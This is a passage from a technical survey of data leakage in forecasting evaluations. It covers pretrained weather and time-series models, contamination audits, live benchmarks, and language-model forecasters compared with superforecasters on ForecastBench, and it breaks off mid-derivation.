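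Splitting data by place doesn't prevent leakage when the same event affects many places at once. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, predicted the share of customers without power in US East Coast counties on 28 days of widespread outages. The average error was 6.0 percentage points with a random split, 6.1 when they left out one state at a time, and 7.8 when they left out a whole date. Leaving out a state still lets the model train on the same storm's damage in neighbouring states, which probably explains why the error barely rose in that test.

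Even the test by date was not a forecast, because the models trained on storms from after the test date as well as before it, and their weather inputs came from a reanalysis of the day itself. The models often failed to beat the baseline, though this looks somewhat worse than it is because the baseline was the average of the test data.

Shared shocks also leak when the evaluator splits each series correctly in time but at different dates. Suppose station A has records for 2001–2010 and station B for 2001–2020, and the evaluator trains one model on the first 70% of each. Station A's test period, 2008–2010, then falls entirely within station B's training period, 2001–2014. If severe haze hit both stations in 2009, the model is trained on station B's record of it and then tested on station A's.

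All series therefore need the same cut-off date. Training outcomes at every station have to come from before it (with the gap described in the previous section), and any averages or scaling constants have to be calculated from data before it. A cut-off at the end of 2007 removes seven years of station B's data from training. A rolling-origin test recovers them by moving the cut-off forward for all stations together. A station whose records begin after the cut-off can be used only to test forecasts for new places.

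Stations that share a cut-off are still not independent tests. If forecast errors at the 35 Bangladeshi stations were as correlated as their daily rainfall (about 0.31), 35 forecasts for the same day would provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Alve and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole test years when they calculated their confidence intervals.

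## Pretrained forecasting models tested on years they were trained on

An evaluator who needs one cut-off date for every place and series normally picks the date and fits the model to earlier data. The developers of a pretrained model have already chosen its cut-off, usually as late as they could because more data tends to make a better model. Retraining the model for each origin of a rolling test would take far too much computing. A hindcast over the training years therefore partly measures the model's fit to its training data. Only data from after the cut-off provides a clean test, and it accumulates only as time passes.

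### Two hindcasts of the same weather models

Two or three years outside a model's training data are enough to test next-day weather forecasts but far too few to test forecasts of slower processes. In *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction*, de Burgh-Day, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology when they tested forecasts one to four weeks ahead. They ran two hindcasts with GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, both AI weather models that step forward six hours at a time. This version of GraphCast had trained on ERA5 for 1979–2017 and then on ECMWF analyses for 2016–2021, while FourCastNetV2 had trained on ERA5 for 1979–2015.

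| | Long hindcast | Short hindcast |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 1981 to December 2018 | January 2022 to June 2024 |
| Starts | 456, one a month | 60, two a month |
| Overlap with training | All years for GraphCast, all but 2016–2018 for FourCastNetV2 | None |
| Physics-based rival | ACCESS-S2, the Bureau's seasonal system, 9 runs per start | GC5, a newer UK Met Office model, 9 runs per start |

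In the long hindcast, both AI models were slightly more skilful than ACCESS-S2 in the first week. By weeks three and four, they were about level with a single ACCESS-S2 run and behind the average of its nine runs. Some of the gap with that average is the usual benefit of averaging an ensemble, since each AI model made only one forecast per start. The researchers think the ocean also matters, because ACCESS-S2 simulates it and the AI models have no information from below the surface.

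The short hindcast gave similar results. In both periods, the AI models generally matched the physics-based ensemble mean at shorter leads and its individual members at longer ones. This agreement is decent evidence that the models' skill in the long hindcast didn't come mainly from memorising the training data. A memorised six-hour change should also help very little by week three, because the forecast has by then passed through more than fifty of the network's own outputs. In one case, GraphCast largely missed a pulse of tropical cloud and wind in March 2012, a year in its training data, while FourCastNetV2 and ACCESS-S2 followed it for about 17 days.

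The two hindcasts differ in more than their overlap with the training years, which limits the comparison. GC5 needed too much computing to run over 38 years, so the AI models are compared with a different physics-based model in each period. If the AI models' advantage shrank in the short period, the cause could be the loss of overlap or the stronger physics-based model. ACCESS-S2 has been the Bureau's operational system since October 2021, so its archived live forecasts might help to separate these two explanations.

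The short period also has too few forecasts to calculate a climatology from, because at most three share a calendar start date. It contains few cases of the slow patterns that matter most for Australia, such as the Madden–Julian Oscillation (the tropical pulse that GraphCast missed, which recurs every 30 to 60 days). Sixty starts are a small sample even for ordinary weather. If the true correlation at one place were 0.3, 95% of measured values would fall between 0.05 and 0.51 with 60 independent starts, and between 0.21 and 0.38 with 456.

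De Burgh-Day and colleagues call the design a compromise because the long hindcast probably overstates the AI models' skill and the short one is too small. They don't regard the two together as a substitute for a larger independent test. The 36 starts from 2016–2018 fall after FourCastNetV2's training data, so using them as an extra test of that model would make the design slightly cleaner. So would removing the advantage both AI models got from starting with ERA5 at 00:00, which uses observations from up to nine hours later, though that advantage should have faded long before week three.

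### How test data reach a time-series model

Developers of pretrained time-series models train one network on thousands of unrelated series, such as electricity demand, road traffic and retail sales, and users then apply it to a new series without further fitting. It is often hard to tell what data these models were trained on, whereas weather modellers know that a network trained on ERA5 to 2015 has used the whole record up to that year.

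Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, describe two kinds of contamination. In the direct kind, the test set is inside the training data. They traced the 401 datasets behind 22 published models and found that only 6%, about 24 datasets, had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Teams regularly test their models on data that other teams used for training. ETTh1, the transformer dataset that reversed the ranking of DLinear and PatchTST earlier, was part of the training data for Lag-Llama.

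Overlaps between training and test data are easy to miss because datasets circulate under several names and in altered form. The electricity dataset "Elecdemand" is a subset of "Australian Electricity Demand" with its values divided by 1,000. Amazon trained its Chronos models on solar power data from every US state, and the popular benchmark GIFT-Eval tests models on the Alabama portion at different time steps. In documented cases, leakage between training and test sets improved scores by more than 50%.

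The second kind is indirect. Suppose a model trains on the DAX, the German share index, through the crash of early 2020, and an evaluator then uses it to forecast the American S&P 500 for the same weeks. The model has not trained on the S&P 500, but it can reproduce the shape of the crash from the DAX. Searching the training data for the S&P 500 would not reveal the problem. This is the problem of shared shocks from the previous section, across the whole training corpus. The remedy in principle is again a single cut-off date for every series, but only the developers can apply it.

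One response is to test models on data that earlier benchmarks rarely or never included. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called TIME from 50 such datasets, which makes it less likely that a model was trained directly on the test data. This could still happen, because some of the data come from government portals that are also open to model developers, and anyone training a later model can use the published benchmark.

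### Auditing a model for its test data

A low error is poor evidence that a model trained on a dataset, because a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast anyway. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, look instead at how the model responds to a little more training. Their idea is that a network which has already learned a dataset will improve on it quickly while its parameters hardly move. The audit has five steps:

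1. Fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset for a few passes. After each pass $t$, record the error $\ell_t$ and the distance $w_t$ that the main parameters have moved from their starting values.
2. Calculate the relative fall in error, $d_t = (\ell_0-\ell_t)/\ell_0$, and the efficiency of the adaptation, $a_t = d_t/w_t$.
3. Do the same with reference models of similar design and size that did not train on the dataset, and compare the results. This allows for datasets that are simply easy.
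4. Turn the comparison into a probability of contamination with a logistic regression, which has learned from datasets whose status is on record.
5. Flag the dataset if its score is higher than that of every clean dataset in a validation set.

Li and colleagues tested the method on six pretrained models and report that it detected contamination better than ten alternatives adapted from research on language models. However, the labels come from the developers' documentation, so a dataset that a developer used but did not list counts as clean. The fifth step is especially vulnerable to this error, because one mislabelled dataset with a high score raises the threshold, and the method then misses other contaminated datasets.

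The rule in step five also protects against false positives less than it seems to. If clean datasets all behave alike, a new one will score above the highest of $n$ others with probability $1/(n+1)$, which is 1% for 100 clean datasets but 17% for five. For the first version of Moirai, a model from Salesforce, only five of the 137 audited datasets were clean according to the documentation, so a threshold set for that model alone would be unreliable.

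This kind of audit needs the model's weights and a set of uncontaminated reference models, and it addresses only the direct kind of contamination. Testing on data from after the model's release avoids both kinds.

### A later test set in a familiar domain

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, compared thirteen forecasters on a post-release holdout: four classical statistical methods, three machine-learning models trained on each dataset, and six pretrained models. Every forecast started on 1 January 2026, which they say was after the release of all six pretrained models. The test covered 2,254 series in seven groups, far more than the nine zones in Nicolaysen's holdout of Nordic carbon intensity, but it had only one forecast origin, compared with Nicolaysen's 14.

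The table shows the mean absolute scaled error (lower is better) of the best method of each type. The last column compares the best pretrained model with the best of the other seven methods.

| Group | Series | Best classical | Best trained on the dataset | Best pretrained | Pretrained advantage over classical | Over all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 | 26% | 21% |
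| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 | 28% | 11% |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 | 17% | 17% |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 | 12% | 5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 | 13% | 1% |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 | −11% | −11% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 | 1% | 1% |

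The researchers decided the winners by average rank across series. One Danish series that was almost always zero changed the group's mean error by six orders of magnitude before they removed it, but it barely affected the ranks. Pretrained models won the first five groups. On electricity, the classical method Theta ranked first, although several pretrained models were statistically level with it. On exchange rates, none of the thirteen was distinguishable from repeating past values. The pretrained models were also overconfident. Moirai 2.0 was the worst of them, with only 71% of outcomes falling inside its 80% prediction intervals, compared with about 89% for Theta.

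The researchers found that the advantage did not vary with the strength of a series' seasonal cycle or its amount of noise. It was largest on Wikipedia page views, which make up most of the training data of TimesFM, Google's pretrained model. TimesFM's developers describe a corpus of about 100 billion page-view values ending in late 2023, so it cannot include the test values from 2026, but the model was trained on many series of the same type.

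To test this, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared the pretrained models with each other on the same series, so that the difficulty of a series affects all of them. The two TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the three Chronos models on Wikipedia and 0.09 places better elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi interpret this as an effect of familiarity and describe it as a modest association.

The reported effect size of 0.13 is modest. TimesFM's lead on a random Wikipedia series exceeds its lead on a random series from another source about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The newest TimesFM had an error 6% below that of the newest Chronos on daily page views and 3% below on weekly ones. On monthly page views, which TimesFM also trained on, it was slightly worse. These differences are too small to account for most of the 17–28% advantage over classical methods. On the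 weekly series, all six pretrained models beat the best classical method by 24–28%, whatever their training data.

Wikipedia traffic may suit any model that learns from many series at once. An LSTM network trained only on the weekly dataset beat the classical methods on it by 20%. But that explanation doesn't account for the results on the other two groups, where the best locally trained network was 6% better than the best classical method on daily page views and 5% worse on monthly ones. Something in the pretraining helps a lot there. It could be familiarity with Wikipedia, if the Chronos and Moirai corpora also contain some page views, and the comparison between families would then understate the effect of that familiarity.

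The very small *p*-value (below 0.00001) is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test treats the series as independent. All 1,500 Wikipedia forecasts start on the same day, so a change in site traffic that January would affect them together. The model families also differ in age, as two of the three Chronos models belong to an older generation. A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, once with page views and once without, and compare the two copies on 2026 data, but only a group with the budget to pretrain a model could run it.

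If the inference holds, whether familiarity with a domain makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used for. TimesFM's training on Wikipedia traffic will also help someone forecasting that traffic in live use, so a test on held-out dates measures its skill there fairly. The same score would overstate how well the model forecasts hospital admissions, much as skill at existing monitoring stations overstates skill at new places. Testing for that use means holding out whole domains, which would require developers to publish what they trained on.

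### Live benchmarks

Researchers have set up several benchmarks that collect forecasts continually. A forecast issued before its outcome exists can't benefit from either kind of contamination, though the model may still be familiar with the domain.

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that Meyer and some of the same colleagues built. Several times a day, the platform opens a round for a group of series and gives participants the latest 1,000 values of each. Participants must submit forecasts covering the next one or three days before the next value arrives, 15 minutes or an hour later, and the platform rejects late forecasts. It also archives every version of the data.

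*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the code-sharing site GitHub. Models forecast how many issues, code changes and new followers 400 popular projects will attract. The LiveHouse-TS benchmark from Wen and colleagues uses public feeds of weather, river levels, Bitcoin prices and other data. It scores a model only on outcomes that arrive after the model joins, and it allows only inputs that were public when the forecast was due.

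| | *TS-Arena* | Impermanent | LiveHouse-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 186 energy series from Europe and the US | Activity in 400 GitHub projects | 17 datasets in 11 domains, 10 of them scored so far |
| Length of forecasts | 1 or 3 days | 1 day to 1 month | 6 hours to 1 week for the scored datasets |
| Period of first results | 2025 | Up to 12 February 2026 | June 2026 |

*TS-Arena* produced its first results by running the models retrospectively over 2025 rather than live. Each model entered only from its release date, so the test is a post-release holdout, with more than 5,000 rounds. For each pair of models, *TS-Arena* compares errors in the rounds that both entered, and it uses these results to rate the models on the Elo scale from chess. Chronos-2 came first with 1289, ahead of TiRex with 1270 and Moirai 2.0 with 1263. The best simple baseline, which repeats the last seasonal cycle,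 had 922. Under the usual Elo formula, Chronos-2 would beat TiRex in about 53% of rounds and that baseline in about 89%.

Average errors are less reliable for comparing these models. TiRex had a lower average error than Chronos-2 (0.682 against 0.732), but it joined in May and Chronos-2 in October, so the averages cover different seasons. The team calculated the Elo intervals by replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, so they show how much the order matters but not how the ratings would change with different days. The intervals are also no narrower for models with a long record. Chronos-2's is 183 points wide after 1,488 rounds, and an older Chronos model's is 182 points wide after 5,090.

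On Impermanent, the four pretrained models ranked in the top four of eleven, and TimesFM led on three of the four measures. The snapshot contains only about four or five forecast dates for each frequency. Some of those forecasts can't have been live, because the monthly series start on 1 October 2025 and Chronos-2 was released on 17 October.

The probability scores on Impermanent are also odd. The benchmark divides each score by the score of a model that always predicts zero. By the median ratio, the pretrained models' point forecasts had 21–39% less error than the zero forecast, but their probability forecasts scored worse than it, with ratios of 1.06 for TimesFM and more than 2 for the rest. A sensible probability forecast normally scores better than its own central value, so the scaling may be wrong, and TimesFM's large lead on that measure is doubtful.

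Wen and colleagues report that Chronos-2 ranks first on three static benchmarks, including TIME, when scored by continuous ranked probability score. On LiveHouse-TS, it fell to near the bottom of the pretrained models, while Moirai 2.0 and Toto rose to the top. They conclude that static rankings may not carry over to live use.

The scores behind this reversal look wrong. On hourly Bitcoin prices, Moirai 2.0 had a typical error 18% higher than Chronos-2's, yet its probability score was 14 times better. Chronos-2's probability score was slightly worse than that of repeating past prices, although its point forecasts had 43% less error. On several datasets, the twelve models' probability scores split into the same two groups, about a factor of ten apart, with Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and all the classical methods in the worse group. Models as accurate as Chronos-2 should not score like a moving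 average. The most likely cause is that the two groups' scores were on different scales or covered different forecasts.

An appendix to the same study supports this suspicion. The researchers compare each pair of models there only on forecasts that both made. Chronos-2 comes first on the probability score, winning 63% of its comparisons, against 62% for TiRex and 55% for Moirai 2.0. In four weekly snapshots, the lead passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM and TabPFN-TS, another pretrained model. The first three also lead the static benchmarks.

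## Testing language models on events that have already happened

Live benchmarks such as *TS-Arena* ask models to extend a series of numbers. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, can also put a probability on events that have no such series, such as a ceasefire or a change of government. Researchers usually score these forecasts with the Brier score. Many start with a hindcast:

1. Collect yes-or-no questions that people asked in the past and whose outcomes are now known. Many come from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people bet on events and the price of a "yes" contract serves as a probability.
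2. Choose a forecast origin for each question, ideally after the model's training cutoff.
3. Give the model the question and let it search the web, but only for pages dated before the origin.
4. Compare its probabilities with the outcomes and with a baseline, such as the market price at the origin.

Testing on past events is appealing because resolved questions are plentiful and researchers don't have to wait for outcomes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) samples 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), adds 20 events a day. At that rate, collecting 3,000 events would take five months, and the last of them would still have to resolve.

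### How outcomes leak into the test

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe three main leaks. One comes from choosing questions because they have resolved. For example, a hindcast run in 2025 could include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, because her death in 2022 resolved it. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster who realises that the question has resolved by 2025 can deduce that the answer is "no".

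Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. One asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by August 2024. If those questions were otherwise as hard as the rest, a model that exploited all of them would cut its Brier score by about 10%. Keeping only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test avoids this problem.

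Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so its existence suggests the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned a small 2021 language model on earlier questions from one of these datasets and gave it no news. It reached up to 80% accuracy on later four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%.

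The second leak comes from web search. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the dates to January–September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the organisation's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Publishers often update pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments can contain later news.

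A search engine's ranking can leak information about later events even when every page is correctly dated. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently ranked the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after COVID-19 appeared. Removing pages that contain obvious later news doesn't fix the ranking. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a stored collection of old pages with an equally old or very simple search method, though this would probably find less useful material.

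Even a small leak can matter when the margin is narrow. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, describes a system that equalled *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. According to a review, *AI forecasting in 2026: what 11 analyses say*, this was a hindcast on two rounds of already resolved questions. The system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111, where lower is better, and the system's developers found leakage in 1.65% of search results. Answering 50% on a question scores 0.25. If a leaked answer lowers the score on a question by that much, leaks on little more than 1% of the questions would account for the 0.003 margin.

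The third leak comes from treating the published training cutoff as exact. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o, and the model normally answered that it had no record of later events. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. This isn't conclusive evidence of later training data, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. But developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may become unreliable, rather than to separate training data from test data, and they may fine-tune a model on more recent material.

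The release date is a stricter boundary, as long as the developer doesn't change the model afterwards or add recent facts to its standing instructions. Using it turns the hindcast into a post-release holdout, but also shortens the period available for testing. Three months after a model's release, for example, an evaluator cannot yet run a clean test of its six-month forecasts.

Questions from a short period also tend to depend on the same few events. Suppose many questions about 2025 have a 2/3 chance of "yes" under one winner of the 2024 US election and a 1/3 chance under the other, and the election is a toss-up at the forecast origin. A forecaster who answers 50% to all of them has an expected Brier score of 0.25. One who assumes a winner has an expected score of 0.22 if right and 0.33 if wrong, which is worse on average. But if many forecasters enter, some will assume the right winner,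 and one of them will probably rank first. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing over several separate periods with different origins.

### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Evaluators often look for memorised outcomes by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on later ones. They treat a much better score on the earlier questions as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. They split each set of questions at its median date. Four of the five models still did significantly better on the older half, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score measured relative to human forecasts of the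 same questions.

The models did better because their information was fresher. A model trained on data up to December has much more relevant background for a question that resolves in January than for one that resolves in August. Memorised outcomes help only on questions that resolved before the training cutoff, so the gap in scores reflects both effects.

Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data from before a model's training cutoff can separate its forecasting skill from leakage. The measured error on those events is the error the model would have without leakage, minus the reduction due to leakage. If the measured Brier score is 0.10, the leakage-free score could be anything from 0.10 to 1, so leakage could account for anything from nothing to 0.90. Adding questions would make the measured score more precise but wouldn't show how much leakage had lowered it. Even a score that stays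 flat across the cutoff doesn't rule out leakage, because the leakage-free score could be worse before the cutoff, with leakage making up the difference.

They also work out how much a partial memory of the outcome helps. Let $Y$ be the outcome (1 or 0), $P_{\text{hon}}$ the probability that the model would give without leakage, and $w$ the fraction of the way that leaked information moves the forecast towards the outcome:

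$$P = (1-w)\,P_{\text{hon}} + w\,Y .$$

Subtracting $Y$ from both sides gives the remaining error,

$$P - Y = (1-w)(P_{\text{hon}} - Y) .$$

If $b_0 = (P_{\text{hon}}-Y)^2$ is the honest Brier score on the question, the measured score is $(1-w)^2 b_0$. Leakage has therefore lowered it by

$$b_0 - (1-w)^2 b_0 = b_0\,w(2-w) .$$

Suppose memorisation moves a forecast a fraction $w$ of the way to the actual outcome. This removes a share $w(2-w)$ of the Brier score and so inflates the model's measured skill. Full memorisation ($w=1$) removes the whole error, $w=0.5$ removes 75% of it, and even $w=0.3$ removes 51%. For example, if the forecast without leakage was 30% for an event that happened, moving halfway to the outcome raises it to 65% and lowers the Brier score from 0.49 to 0.12.

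Because of the factor $b_0$, leakage helps most on questions with surprising outcomes. A good forecaster can also show the most skill on these questions, so the average rate of contamination is a poor guide to how much a score is inflated. The formula assumes that leaked information always pulls the forecast towards the truth, which won't hold if the model picked up a false report.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open-weight model on text that included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The two copies' training text differed only in whether these documents stated the outcomes. The gap between the copies' Brier scores rose from about zero for questions with no documents to 0.01 with one document each, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. The formula predicted the gap well except on the hardest fifth of the questions, where its predictions were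 too high.

### Two ways to measure the leakage

Separating leakage from fresher information requires a reference from outside the hindcast. Zhang and Stadie propose two. The first is a known cutoff. A model's background information should go out of date gradually, while its memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If $m(g)$ is the average error on questions that resolve $g$ days after the cutoff, with negative values for earlier ones, the jump

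$$J = \lim_{g \downarrow 0} m(g) - \lim_{g \uparrow 0} m(g)$$

measures the leakage at the boundary. It doesn't show how much leakage there was a year earlier. The jump can also be too small if news of the last outcomes never reached the training data.

The second reference is a clean comparison model, which has not been trained on the outcomes but loses skill over time at the same rate as the tested model. Its error also rises from the earlier questions to the later ones, but only because of staleness. If the tested model's error rises by 0.05 and the comparison model's by 0.04, the estimated inflation is 0.01. The comparison model can be weaker overall, but it must respond to fresh information in the same way. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used an old, poorly matched model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, the estimated inflation for one tested model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched comparison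 had shown no significant leakage.

The method based on a known cutoff detected the planted outcomes but overstated their effect. It measured a jump of 0.052, while the true inflation averaged 0.024 per question. About 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model also leaned towards "no" on later questions and did worse on them, which widened the jump.

Among real models, Zhang and Stadie found one clear signal. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with archived live forecasts from two earlier OpenAI models. Jumps at dates with no cutoff were as large as 0.048, so the signal stands out, but not by a wide margin. Three other flagship models showed no significant jump at their cutoffs, and comparisons with a matched model showed no significant inflation in five models. Those comparisons could reliably detect only inflation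 of about 0.05–0.10 or more, so they don't rule out smaller leaks.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) avoids these problems by asking only about events that haven't happened yet. Its *market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and its *dataset questions* come from templates applied to regularly updated data. One dataset question might be whether a share price will be higher in 30 days than it is now. The organisers publish a new set of questions every two weeks, and forecasts are due within a day.

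In July 2024, 39 superforecasters spent nine days on 200 of the first questions. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

By October 2025 the gap was smaller. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. This 0.020 gap is less than half the smallest leak that Zhang and Stadie's comparisons could reliably detect, so a hindcast would have been a poor way to measure it. The leading models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues extended that trend to estimate when the models would match the superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely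 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the models probably had.

| Questions | Projected parity in October 2025 (95% interval) | Reported parity |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | July 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | July 2026, "likely" |

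The projections were largely accurate, though their intervals were wide. They may have been slightly pessimistic because they were based mostly on models with simple prompts, whereas the systems that caught up use web search and combine several models.

The top system in July came from Cassi AI. A test comparing its accuracy with that of the superforecasters gave a *p*-value of 0.41, and the values for the best entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.15. These values are too high to show a difference in accuracy, but that doesn't establish that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

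The main caveat is that the human forecasts date from 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest models and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the adjustment for difficulty. For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's, which assumes that the market was equally accurate in 2024 and 2026. If prices became more accurate as the markets grew, the adjustment would favour the superforecasters.

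An independent analysis by Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the superforecasters scored 0.017 better than the market (95% interval 0.002 to 0.035), but on only 57 resolved market questions. Cassi's system scored 0.022 better than the market on its own questions (95% interval 0.006 to 0.040). The difference of 0.005 is less than half its standard error, so these results give little evidence about which of the two is better on market questions.

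In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objected to the announcement, though it sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. It argued that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and didn't update their forecasts, whereas teams that discuss and revise do better. The criticism is only partly fair, because Karger and colleagues report that the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts for roughly the second half of the nine days. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 to replace the old baseline.

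Good Judgment also asked whether the top systems make their own forecasts or rely on market prices. Questions on the main leaderboard come with a market price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculated that 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After a correction for multiple tests, none was significantly better. The due-date price is a slightly harder baseline than the older price the entrants received. The superforecasters had the older price too, so copying alone can't explain a lead over them, but an entry's score is weak evidence of its own skill until it is compared with the market price's score.

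### How accuracy varies with lead time

Another criticism, made in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, is that the questions resolved so far lean towards short-range topics with plenty of data, while longer-range questions that need more judgement are still open. The benchmark's rules support this. Forecasters answer dataset questions at leads of 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days and 3, 5 and 10 years, but a new system can appear on the main leaderboard 50 days after entering, when only its 7-day and 30-day forecasts have come due. The superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024 have had time to resolve at leads of up to a year, and their three-year forecasts will come due in July 2027.

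The adjustment for difficulty is meant to account for such differences, but it can't show how a new system performs at lead times its forecasts haven't reached. For the newest systems, parity in July 2026 therefore mostly concerns forecasts a few weeks ahead. Long market questions have the same problem, because those that resolve early are not a random sample of all those asked.

A plot of ForecastBench scores against lead time would be hard to interpret anyway. One of its templates asks whether the temperature at a French weather station will be higher on a future date than it is today. If temperature follows the autoregressive series used earlier, the expected Brier score of the best forecast is

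$$\frac14 - \frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1-a^h}{2} .$$

For $a=0.9$, the best possible score is 0.24 at one day, 0.21 at seven days and 0.17 at thirty, so the question gets easier as the lead grows. After an unusually warm day, the temperature a month later will probably be lower, while the next day's could easily be higher or lower. The fraction inside the formula is the skill of the best forecast against persistence, which also rises with lead. For a share price that follows a random walk, the best possible score is 0.25 at every lead.

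Market questions are more informative because the market price is a natural baseline at each lead. Yang and colleagues ran a live test on Prophet Arena, which asks for forecasts at several times before each event. The models' Brier scores improved as the outcome approached. Some models beat the market at longer leads, but the market did better close to the outcome. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the models being slower to use new information, even though the models received recent news and the latest prices. A model's average score against the market therefore depends on how many of its forecasts were made in the last few days before the outcome.

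If a model has no access to search, its latest information dates from its training cutoff, so a question that resolves next week may require a forecast eight months ahead. Two models with different cutoffs therefore have different lead times on the same question.

### Results since July 2026

Later live results are also close. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and AI systems, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that enters an AI system in the tournament, and had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

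Each season, Metaculus, the forecasting site behind the Cup, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported on 1 December that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, with a *p*-value of 0.935. They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer season. These human forecasts are current, so the comparison avoids one objection to ForecastBench. However, Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's quarterly contests include only short-term questions.

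Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that it is unclear how far this extends to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on questions of the form "if X happens, will Y follow?" Both people and AI systems have also struggled to predict progress in AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, that year. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this miss alone proves little, but he cites many other forecasts that also underestimated AI.

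## How hindcast scores have compared with live results

A model can score better on hindcasts than on live forecasts even if it uses no information from after the forecast date, because modellers usually try many versions and report the best one. Part of that version's score is luck, which doesn't carry over to new forecasts. Live scores can also be lower because the live period is harder to predict, the system has changed, or people have acted on the forecasts and altered the outcome.

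### The best of many skill-free models

Suppose $N$ models have no skill, so their measured scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are pure chance, normally distributed with mean zero and a standard error of one. Let $M$ be the highest. For any positive $t$, $e^{tM}$ is one of the terms in the sum of all the $e^{tz_i}$, so it cannot exceed the sum. Each term averages $e^{t^2/2}$, and the exponential function curves upwards, so

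$$e^{t\,E[M]} \le E\!\left[e^{tM}\right] \le N e^{t^2/2}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad E[M] \le \frac{\ln N}{t} + \frac{t}{2} .$$

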